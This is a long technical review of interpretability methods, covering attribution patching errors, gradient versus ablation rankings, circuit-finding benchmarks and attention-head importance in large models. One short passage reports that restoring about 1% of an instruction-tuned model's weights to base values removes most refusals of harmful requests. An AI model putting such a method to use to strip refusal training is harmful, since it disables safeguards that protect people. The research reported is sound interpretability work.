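In the earlier normalisation example, patching −3 to 3 raised the metric by 1.2, but the gradient estimate was 0.77. The second derivative at the starting point is 0.046, so the correction adds ½ × 0.046 × 36 = 0.83, and the reliability score is about 1.1. The corrected estimate is 1.60, which is about 0.4 too high, so its error is about as large as the original's. For a patch that changes the value by only 0.1, the reliability score is 0.02 and the corrected estimate is correct to four decimal places.

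Zhang and Wang's multi-step version deals with overshooting by dividing the patch into K equal steps and computing a new gradient and second-order term at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K². In the example, five steps give 1.22.

When a component is saturated, one step may not be enough to correct the estimate. In the attention example, where the true change is −0.88 and the plain estimate is −0.02, one step gives −0.10 and five steps give −0.92. The reliability score of about 4 correctly flags the plain estimate, even though one step can't fix it. With m = min(a, 1), the first and second derivatives are both zero at a = 2, so one step leaves the estimate at 0. Zhang and Wang treat the reliability score as infinite whenever the estimate is exactly zero, so it still flags a component like this.

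One backward pass gives the right gradient for every component, but computing all the corrections together changes them. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by multiplying the Hessian by the changes in all components at once, which saves a great deal of compute on large models. Each component's correction then includes terms for its interactions with other components, which patching that component alone would not show.

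### Errors before and after correction

Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure, top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. They made corrupted prompts by swapping names in the name-completion task and by replacing one early token with a random one in the factual-recall task. They measured effects on the log-probability of the correct next token.

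| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
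| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

On the name task, five steps removed more than 80% of the error in both GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot, as in the normalisation example, and more than doubled the error. Five steps there improved only a little on the plain estimate.

The estimate did much worse on factual recall, where errors still ranged from 32% to 64% after five correction steps, and larger models didn't remove the problem. The random replacement token can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Wang corrupted prompts the same way in a task about years, and five steps reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B to 6.5%.

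The errors on factual prompts are concentrated in the components with the largest effects. A one-step correction lowered the median error across all of Gemma-2-2B's heads from 7.4% to 0.8% on these prompts. But the median can be low even when the estimates for the top five heads are bad, because the typical head has a small effect that is easy to estimate. The plain estimate also ranks heads less accurately on factual prompts, where its five highest-scoring heads included only 31% to 47% of the true top five, compared with 78% to 88% on the name task, depending on the model.

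Integrated gradients did no better. Zhang and Wang computed it one head at a time, so using more points should bring it closer to the true effect. With ten points, its errors on factual recall were almost the same as those of the five-step correction. On the name task in Pythia-410M, its error rose from 17.26% with ten points to 18.47% with 35. Something other than coarse steps is probably responsible, possibly a mismatch between the quantity that the gradients estimate and the one that the patching run measured. Until someone identifies the cause, it's hard to know how much of the remaining error on facts comes from curvature.

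A bad estimate can cause a circuit search to miss an important head. In GPT-2 Small, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) belongs to the known name-completion circuit and has the seventh-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads, at 0.765. The plain estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads to check them would have missed it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404, which is still only about half the true effect but moves the head up to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend for flagging a component.

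That threshold is set to catch most bad estimates, even if it also raises many false alarms. In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. False alarms use some extra compute, which is acceptable when the alternative is to overlook a head like L4H11.

### Which nonlinearity causes the error

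Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and argue that repairs aimed at the patched component are therefore incomplete. For attention heads this is true almost by definition, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a matrix multiplication, which is linear, so any curvature has to come from later in the network.

Zhang and Wang found that, in three model families, the second derivative of the metric with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of the neuron's own nonlinear function. The two had almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Using the neuron's own second derivative to correct the linear estimate gave errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction.

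This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the paper's local correction omits a factor and would fail even where the local explanation was right. The correction is ½ · f″(z) · δ², where z is the neuron's input and f is its nonlinear function. By the chain rule, this should also be multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. Suppose that f(z) = z² and the metric is 0.01 times the neuron's output. Moving z from 0 to 1 then raises the metric by 0.01, and all of the curvature is in the neuron. The paper's formula gives a correction of 1, which is a hundred times too large. Including the gradient gives exactly 0.01.

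The paper also reports errors for neurons patched after the nonlinear function, which make a better test. Replacing a neuron's input with its value from another prompt has exactly the same effect as replacing its output, so any difference in the estimate's accuracy comes from the neuron's own function. The median error was 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for outputs in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. Most of the error for neuron inputs therefore comes from the neuron's function, contrary to the paper's general claim. Scoring neurons by their outputs avoids most of this error without extra computation, and *AtP* does this for the same reason.

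Queries and keys are a similar case. They feed straight into the softmax, and recomputing it exactly was enough to recover many of the components that *AtP* had found missing. So the downstream explanation fits head outputs well, but when activations feed straight into a nonlinear function, that function can be the main source of error.

Another suspected cause was normalisation, which Nanda had blamed for the poor estimates on the residual stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) by removing normalisation from GPT-2 Small. In each normalisation step, they replaced the size of the current stream with a fixed average. Changing every step at once destroys the model's performance, so they changed one at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. The final model predicted text almost as well as a control fine-tuned for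 equally long with normalisation left in.

They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 name-completion prompts, patching the residual stream before each layer. Removing normalisation did not make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, on a scale where positive numbers mean smaller errors. The removal had clearly worked. A simpler method, which estimates each head's direct effect on the logits by treating normalisation as constant, had an average error of 49% in the original model and exactly 0% in the model without normalisation.

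Normalisation is therefore not the main source of error for the residual stream in this model and task. At least one complete layer followed every point that Baroni and colleagues patched, so the likely causes are the attention softmax and the nonlinear functions in the MLPs. The control rules out a general effect of fine-tuning, but not the possibility that fine-tuning made those parts more nonlinear to compensate for the missing normalisation.

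### Checking estimates with real patching

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) introduced Guided-AP, a different way to reduce the error that involves measuring it for some components. When a researcher actually patches a component, the result shows both its true effect and the error of its estimate. If other components have similar errors, that measurement also helps correct their estimates.

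On a single prompt, Guided-AP works as follows:

1. Compute attribution patching estimates for all components.
2. Divide the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates, and patch a small random sample from each group.
3. Take the median error in the sample and add it to every estimate that nobody has checked. If the true effects in the sample are typically 0.02 lower than the estimates, this subtracts 0.02 from each.
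4. Spend the remaining budget patching the components with the largest estimates, and use their true effects.

Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on names, 26% lower on facts and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement than that of a method that uses the same running time only to check the largest estimates. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the gain came from the many neurons with smaller effects. Guided-AP would therefore offer little benefit to someone who wants only a short list of important neurons.

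The sample needs to be random. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates, which removes the need for a separate sample. This nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks, because those components' errors are not typical.

If Guided-AP usually underestimates a head's effect by a similar amount, its average error on some calibration prompts can be used to correct its estimate of that head's average effect on new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are averages over many prompts in other models, so they don't directly solve the problem in the table above, but they suggest that errors on facts are often systematic and can be learned. But on names, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already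 fine-tuned. Zhang and colleagues think the correction may have been biased because they chose heads for calibration on the prompts where the heads' estimates were largest.

Even a rough check on a few components can show whether the estimates are usable. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by exchanging "left" and "right", and patched the layers that generate the movements. The correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

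Some of the π0.5 estimates had the wrong sign. When an instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for four layers were zero or slightly positive, but the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097. Both models had already been fine-tuned on robot tasks, and the patches changed the attention output of a whole layer, so the result isn't direct evidence about single heads in base language models. But it does show that good agreement in one transformer doesn't guarantee good agreement in another, even with the same instructions and kind of patch.

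### Limits that an accurate estimate inherits

Without these errors, attribution patching would still miss what activation patching misses. *AtP* points out that a component can have a large direct effect and still get a low score, because later components compensate for the patch. Averaging over prompts can also hide heads and neurons that matter only for one name or object, because their average effect across a dataset is small.

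The components with the largest individual effects don't necessarily work together as a circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that exact patching scores produced better circuits than EAP-IG on some tasks but not on others, so how closely a score matches activation patching only partly shows whether it is useful.

An exact score also does not predict what training will change. In the example of m = a × b, removing either part had the same effect, but the first training step changed b far more than a.

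## Gradient rankings tested by removing or keeping components

Pruning a model, or training only part of it, requires choosing a group of components, and even accurate scores for single components can lead to a poor choice. Researchers therefore also test the ranking as a whole by removing a group of components, or keeping only that group, and measuring what the model can still do.

The worry that gradient scores might depend little on the model comes from work on image classifiers, including *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that guided backpropagation, a popular method, still highlighted almost the same pixels. Plain gradients changed, as they should. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still looked like the input image, although the signs of their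 scores no longer matched those from the trained network.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and again found that, on images, every method that leaves the gradient unmodified gives different scores when the weights are randomized. Passing this test shows only that a score depends on the weights. Researchers have since tested separately whether scores pick out the right components.

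### Weight gradients against ablation in small transformers

Ye compared the size of each component's weight gradient with the accuracy lost by ablating that component. The models were four-layer transformers trained from scratch, some to reverse sequences of numbers and others to sort them. Each layer had four heads and an MLP, which makes 20 components. The training sequences had three to seven numbers. The test sequences were longer, with eight to eleven, so the models got only some of them right. Ye used nine random seeds for reversal and ten for sorting.

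The two rankings agreed fairly well on reversal, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The average was 0.27 on sorting, where individual seeds ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing activations with zeros instead of averages gave similar results.

Ye then looked at components whose two ranks differed by at least six places. "Hidden heroes" rank low by gradient and high by ablation, so the gradient underrates them relative to ablation. "Gradient bloats" are the reverse. Removing the two most extreme components of each kind had these effects:

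| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Two underrated components removed | 36.4 | 13.9 |
| Two overrated components removed | 10.1 | 25.4 |

The reversal results fit the paper's argument that gradient size overlooks vital components, but the sorting results count against it. In sorting, removing two components that single ablation had marked as unimportant caused a larger loss than removing two it had marked as vital, so the gradient better predicted the effect of removing two components at once. The difference is uncertain because the losses varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 23.2 points for the overrated components and 9.4 for the underrated ones.

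Part of the disagreement comes from layer depth. On sorting, the average gradient size for heads was 0.139 in the first layer, 0.172 in the second, 0.093 in the third and 0.052 in the fourth. Of the 35 overrated heads across all seeds, 21 were in the second layer and none in the fourth, while 17 of the 31 underrated heads were in the fourth. A likely reason is that an early weight can affect the loss through every later layer, whereas a weight in the last layer has only a short path to the logits. Gradients also shrank with depth on reversal, where the rankings agreed much better, so depth seriously distorts the gradient ranking only when the important components are late in the network. Ranking heads within each layer would remove the depth effect, but Ye ranks all 20 components together.

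Two heads in the second layer were overrated in six of the ten seeds, and Ye also treats this recurrence as evidence that those heads have real roles. But heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so their numbering is arbitrary. With 21 cases spread over four heads, each head would be overrated in about five seeds by chance.

The two rankings also depend on different examples. Ablation can lower accuracy only on sequences that the model gets right. The gradient of the loss comes mostly from the numbers it gets wrong, because the gradient at the correct number's logit has a size of 1 minus that number's probability. This size is 0.01 when the probability is 0.99, and 0.9 when it is 0.1. A large weight gradient on these test sequences may therefore show what further training would change, rather than what the model relies on now. Ye didn't train the models further, so this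 is untested.

### Redundancy, self-repair and the factor of 14

On sorting, removing one overrated component at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, and in two of the ten seeds the model got no sequences right. The paper describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results.

That figure divides the joint loss by the average loss from removing one component. If losses simply added up, removing several components would already produce several times the loss of removing one. Ye doesn't state how many components each joint removal included, but 35 overrated heads over ten seeds averages 3.5 per seed. At 3.1 points each, their losses would add up to about 11 points, so the joint loss is about four times the sum. Any overrated MLPs among the removed components would lower this ratio. In the test that removed exactly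 two components, the loss was 25.4 points, also about four times the expected 6.2.

A factor of four is still a strong interaction. According to Ye, the overrated heads compensate for one another, and the gradient gives them all high scores because it can't detect this. Whether this explanation holds depends on the kind of compensation.

Two components are completely redundant when either one is enough on its own. The gradient for each is then 0, as in the earlier OR example, so complete redundancy can't explain why these heads have large gradients.

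In self-repair, a component changes its output when another is removed and makes up for part of the loss. GPT-2 Small, for example, has backup heads that take over when the name mover heads are ablated. As a result, a component can have a large gradient even though removing it alone causes little loss. Suppose the output is a + r, with a = 1 and a backup r = max(0, 0.8 − a). The backup is inactive at first, so the gradient for a is 1, but removing a activates the backup and lowers the output only from 1 to 0.8. Removing both lowers it to 0.

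Measuring accuracy can produce the same pattern without any repair. Suppose the correct number leads its nearest rival by 2 logits, and two heads each contribute 1.5 to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays correct, but removing both makes it wrong. Removing one head at a time therefore understates how much each contributes. Measuring the change in logits would help distinguish the explanations, but Ye reports only whether whole sequences were correct.

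These results don't carry over directly to attribution patching. Ye's score for a head is the size of the gradient for its value and output matrices. It doesn't compare two prompts, and it leaves out the query and key matrices. The models are also tiny, and each was trained on only one task. Large pretrained models may well have more redundancy, but that needs to be tested separately.

### Keeping only the highest-ranked components

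The opposite test keeps the top of the ranking and replaces everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, applied it to four base models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are name completion, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Components outside the circuit take their activations from a second prompt, usually one with a different answer. The benchmark then computes

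faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)]

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. If m is 3 for the full model and −3 with everything replaced, a circuit with m = 1.5 has a faithfulness of 0.75.

Faithfulness depends on how many components the circuit keeps, so the benchmark measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. It then summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

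- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a constant faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best.

The two measures differ in how they treat components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers. Leaving these out can raise faithfulness above 1. This improves the CPR score but worsens the CMD score, because CMD measures how closely the remaining components reproduce the full model's behavior.

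A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25. The faithfulness of its circuits stays near zero until they contain half the model, then rises to 1 for the full model. An average faithfulness of 0.5 over that second half of the size range gives an area of 0.25.

EAP-IG, the edge method with integrated gradients, did best on average. On name completion in Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for plain edge attribution patching and 0.72 for a random ranking. Exact patching of every edge did much worse on this task, at 0.49, although it was among the best methods on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations: they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once.

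The integration doesn't always need many points. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, averaging the gradients from only the clean and corrupted prompts produced circuits about as good as EAP-IG's on every task except subject-verb agreement.

Rankings of whole heads and MLP layers did worse than rankings of edges, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the same benchmark. It lists a CPR of 0.27, hardly better than chance, for attribution patching of whole components on arithmetic in Llama-3.1.

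### Learning the ranking

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September, trained a ranking directly on the task of keeping the right components. The model's weights stay frozen, and each component has one trainable score, which starts at zero. A training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and a pair of prompts.
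2. Convert the scores into keep weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with larger weights for higher scores.
3. Run the model with each component's output blended between its own value and its value on the second prompt, in proportion to its keep weight.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to favour the correct answer.

Because the budget changes at every step, one ranking has to work for both small and large circuits. Each smaller set of kept components is contained in the larger ones.

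The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start equal, so every component gets the same blend t, which is k divided by the number of components. With ordinary gradient descent, the first update to a score is proportional to t(1 − t) times the component's gradient-times-difference score at that blend, minus the average over all components. Averaging this update over random budgets gives integrated gradients with the most weight on the middle of the path. Later steps differ because the low-scoring components are mostly replaced by then, so the gradient measures what each component contributes when those others are missing.

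Arora and colleagues also introduced compactness, the share of examples on which the circuit still scores the correct answer above the incorrect one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Small circuits therefore count for much more than in CPR. The table gives averages over 12 combinations of task and base model, for rankings of whole heads and MLP layers on the benchmark's validation prompts.

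| Ranking | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, corrupted into clean | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Exact patching, clean into corrupted | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Matryoshka, no learning | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Here, "gradient times input" is the same calculation as attribution patching, with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Integrated gradients worked much better with ten points than with five, mainly because five points had left several tasks near chance. Exact patching in either direction ranked components less well than ten-point integrated gradients did, so errors in the linear estimate can't be the only problem. Copying one clean activation into a corrupted run was hardly better than chance, as expected if most components help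 only when others are intact.

Learning raised CPR from 1.33 to 2.06 but compactness only from 0.47 to 0.48, so its benefit for whole components was almost entirely in larger circuits. Training took fewer backward passes per task (500) than ten-point integrated gradients (1,000 to 10,000).

The gap between the two measures is wider for edges. Matryoshka had an average CPR of 6.59, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, and reached 10.59 on name completion in GPT-2 Small. A value that high means some circuits favour the correct answer more than ten times as strongly as the full model does. Such circuits are good at producing the answer but poorly describe how the model normally behaves. On compactness, Matryoshka averaged 0.83 and EAP-IG 0.93. Choosing small budgets more often during training closed most of this gap but lowered CPR slightly.

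### Where gradient times input collapses

The scores behind the 0.46 average vary widely by task. Gradient times input had a CPR of 0.26 on addition and 0.30 on subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 0.25 and 0.32 on name completion in all four models. On science questions in Gemma-2 2B, its CPR was 1.22.

Arora and colleagues added four arithmetic tasks for Llama-3.1-8B, on addition, months, weekdays and hours. Gradient times input had a CPR of 0.14 on all four, slightly below the 0.17 to 0.18 of a random ranking. CPR can fall below 0.25 only if some circuits favour the wrong answer even more than the model does when everything is replaced. Integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, and Matryoshka between 1.26 and 1.89.

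The collapse affects whole heads and MLP layers but not single neurons. When Arora and colleagues ranked MLP neurons on the same four tasks, gradient times input scored between 1.00 and 1.60, slightly better than integrated gradients, so the method can work on arithmetic. It was still worse at finding small circuits, with a compactness of 0.27 to 0.38 compared with 0.49 to 0.55 for integrated gradients. On subject-verb agreement, it did almost as well as integrated gradients even when ranking whole components.

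Whole MLP layers are the likely cause. In the benchmark's original tasks, the weak gradient methods' results differed from Matryoshka's for MLP layers but largely matched them for attention heads. Replacing a whole layer's output is a large change, and Nanda had already found poor estimates for the first MLP in GPT-2 Small.

Changing the backward pass can fix much of the failure without learning. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* combines its halving of gradients with a softer attention softmax during the backward pass, which reduces saturation. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues, this method scored 1.21 on both addition and subtraction and 1.31 on average, with one backward pass per example. A bad result for gradient times input is therefore weak evidence against gradient methods in general.

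### From activations to the weights that fine-tuning changed

Arora and colleagues also used the learned ranking to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the base model it was fine-tuned from. They ranked groups of weights by how much refusals of harmful requests fell when those weights were restored to their base-model values. Restoring 1% of the parameters removed most refusals, while accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%.

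With the same 1% limit, a gradient method removed fewer refusals and lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 74.7% to 47.5%, compared with 71.7% for the learned ranking. Both rankings need the fine-tuned model as well as the base model, so they locate a change after it has happened. Researchers could use them to check a forecast made from the base model alone, but not to make one.

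### Whether the same ranking comes back

A ranking is of little use for choosing what to train if it would change with a slightly different set of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the score of an edge in GPT-2 Small varies between prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the average score with exact patching, but often larger than the average with edge attribution patching, so the linear estimate adds variation of its own.

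They then searched for circuits with EAP-IG again on 100 resampled datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts, with some repeated and others left out. The models were GPT-2 Small, the base model Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Overlap was lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small, and instruction tuning made little difference.

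Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, some choices of gradient method and averaging produced circuits with an overlap below 0.1 with the typical circuit. But these circuits were very small, with 3 to 12 edges on name completion, so a few borderline edges could change the overlap completely. They also disagreed with the full model's answer on at least about 70% of prompts, so none of them explained the behaviour well. The result gives strong reason to distrust small circuits with a sharp cut-off, but weaker reason to distrust the broad order of components.

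Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes part of the variation to mixing sentence templates. Different templates activate different circuits, so they need separate searches. The paper's method, CEAP, found circuits that were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about equally faithful.

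Resampling can also improve a ranking. One team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe removed edges with inconsistent signs, which help on some samples and hurt on others. This and other changes to edge selection raised CPR on name completion in Llama-3.1 from 2.08 to 2.39. On the multiple-choice task, which has only 110 training examples, the same approach raised CPR from 1.05 to 1.22 but worsened CMD from 0.14 to 0.45.

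The top components in a stable ranking can still work poorly as a group. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in four models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed many more edges to be comparably faithful. ACDC tests each edge in a model that already lacks the edges it has removed, so its results can reflect the loss of a backup.

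### Finding heads without gradients

Removing many heads at once can also produce the ranking itself. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set random groups of heads to zero, measured task accuracy each time, and fitted a regression to estimate each head's effect. The regression favours solutions in which most effects are zero, so if only a few heads matter, it needs far fewer runs than there are heads to find them.

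Testing each head of Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024 evaluations, and repeating this sweep for each of five removals takes 5,120. Compressed sensing used 100 evaluations on maths word problems. Removing the five heads it found lowered accuracy by 48.4 points, compared with 47.9 for the single sweep and 55.4 for the repeated one. In a separate average over three seeds, the drop was 40.6 points, so the result varies somewhat with the random groups. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about one point.

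The regression assumes that effects add up and treats interactions as noise, but it can still detect some redundancy. If either of two heads is enough, removing one alone changes nothing. Some random groups are missing both heads, and the regression then attributes part of the loss to each. If each head is absent from a tenth of the runs, its estimated effect is about a tenth of the loss from removing both. Because the regression favors zero coefficients, it may still set an effect that small to zero.

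With 100 evaluations, the method recovered only a third of the top five heads from the single sweep. This low recovery matters less because two heads alone, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16, account for a loss of 35 points. Keeping only the task-specific heads and removing most others left the model performing badly, so these heads are necessary for the task but far from sufficient. Bair and colleagues also set aside a few heads whose removal damaged many tasks at once.

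All six models were instruction-tuned, so the rankings don't describe base models directly. But Matryoshka attribution ranked the same two heads highly in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks involving addition, subtraction and months. The model relied on these heads for arithmetic both before and after instruction tuning.

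## Attention heads that matter across many tasks in OPT-66B

The two arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B matter for closely related tasks. Bansal and colleagues looked for heads that matter across less similar tasks in OPT-66B, a base model with 66 billion parameters. They tested it on 14 tasks covering science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. The model did these tasks by in-context learning, with its weights fixed and zero, one or five solved examples before the question in the prompt.

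### A head score from pruning research

Bansal and colleagues scored each attention head with a form of gradient times activation:

score of head h = average over examples of | A · ∂L/∂A |

Here A is the head's output at every position and L is the loss on the correct answer.

The formula comes from research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting parts of them. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov et al., 2016) derived it for image classifiers as a linear estimate of how much deleting a component changes the loss.

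Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, derived the same formula for attention heads differently. They multiplied each head's output A by a switch ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and scored the head by the average of |∂L/∂ξ|. A small change in ξ changes the output by A times that amount, so ∂L/∂ξ at ξ = 1 is A · ∂L/∂A.

Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling out. If deleting a head would raise the loss by 0.5 on one example and lower it by 0.5 on another, the signed average is 0, while the average absolute value is 0.5. Molchanov and colleagues point out that the signed average tends towards zero for every component of a fully trained network, as the average weight gradient does. The scores still vary between examples. If they are normally distributed with mean zero and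 standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so it measures how widely a component's estimated effect varies.

Losing the sign of the effect seems acceptable for pruning. Even when Molchanov and colleagues measured the true effects by ablation, deleting the components with the smallest effects in either direction gave better accuracy than deleting those that seemed most harmful.

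They also found that raw scores are hard to compare between layers. In an image classifier fine-tuned to recognise birds, the scores' average rank correlation with ablation was 0.73 within a layer but only 0.14 across the whole network. Dividing each layer's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares raised the network-wide correlation to 0.73. Michel and colleagues rescaled their scores in the same way. The formula for OPT-66B doesn't include this rescaling, so the clustering of high-scoring heads in its middle layers may partly reflect differences in scale between layers.

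Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT, an early language model, without noticeably hurting performance. Ranking the heads by gradient also worked better than ranking them by the effect of ablating each one separately. But BERT had already been fine-tuned for the task, so the result didn't show which heads a base model uses.

### Why the MLP layers got a different score

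OPT-66B has 64 layers, each with one MLP, which Bansal and colleagues call a feed-forward network, and 72 attention heads, for a total of 4,608 heads. Ablating each component separately on 14 tasks in three prompt settings takes 2,688 evaluations for the MLPs and 193,536 for the heads. The gradient score takes one forward and backward pass over the data for each of the 42 combinations of task and setting.

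Bansal and colleagues scored the MLP layers by ablating them and the attention heads by using gradients. An MLP layer's score is a measured change in accuracy, and a head's score is an estimated change in loss, so the two kinds of score can't be ranked together.

### What the model could lose

For each task, Bansal and colleagues set the outputs of the lowest-ranked heads to zero, 10% of all heads at a time, and measured accuracy after each step. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads. With no solved examples in the prompt, it held until they had removed only about 20% of the MLP layers, and with one or five examples, until about 10%.

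Each task used its own ranking, so the result doesn't mean that the same 70% of heads were dispensable for every task. A further test removed both kinds of component together, using scores averaged over the tasks:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | Fall in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

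The removals in the first row take out about 24 billion parameters, more than a third of the model.

The average probably somewhat overstates the model's robustness. Accuracy can't fall far on a task the full model already does badly on, and OPT-66B had low accuracy on MultiRC, a reading test. On two other tasks, accuracy without solved examples rose after 70% of the heads were removed. Removing a single MLP layer could also raise or lower accuracy on some tasks by as much as 20 points.

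Some heads may be removable only because others can do the same job. A low score also describes a head only at the stage of training when it was measured. Michel and colleagues tracked a small translation model through training and found that most heads were about equally important in the first two epochs (passes through the training data). A large group of dispensable heads appeared only later. Bansal and colleagues suggest that training OPT-66B on many tasks might increase its number of important components, but they didn't test this.

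### How similar the rankings were

The head rankings were positively correlated for every pair of tasks in all three prompt settings, and every correlation was statistically significant. But with 4,608 heads, a rank correlation of only about 0.04 is enough for significance at the level used, so the sizes of the correlations are more informative. Without solved examples in the prompt, the ranking for ReCoRD, a reading test with long passages, had a correlation of just 0.13 with the rankings for COPA, which tests cause and effect, and Winogrande, which tests what pronouns refer to.

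Changing only the number of solved examples also reordered the heads considerably. For the same task, the average correlation between settings was 0.37 to 0.41. Some of the disagreement between tasks may therefore come from the form of the prompt.

A more practical test is to prune the model for one task using another task's ranking. Removing up to half the heads by their ReCoRD ranking hardly affected accuracy on COPA or Winogrande, but accuracy had dropped sharply by the time 70% were removed. Bansal and colleagues also found that the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD shared 71% of their members with the top 30% for COPA and 76% with those for Winogrande, compared with the 30% expected from random rankings.

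They take this as evidence that the heads important for ReCoRD are also important for the other two tasks. That is fair, but the drop in accuracy suggests that the heads outside the overlap matter too. The top 30% is 1,382 heads, so about 400 of COPA's top heads were not among ReCoRD's.

The 71% overlap is also surprisingly high for a correlation of 0.13. If the order were random within the top group and within the rest, that overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.37, so the two rankings must partly reverse each other elsewhere. With one solved example in the prompt, the ReCoRD ranking did less damage to the other tasks, and with five the difference faded.

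### One ranking averaged over 14 tasks

Bansal and colleagues also averaged each head's score over all 14 tasks to produce a single ranking. With 70% of heads removed, the model did better on ReCoRD when this ranking determined which heads to remove than when ReCoRD's own ranking did. Scores from a single dataset are noisy, and averaging over tasks probably cancels some of the noise.

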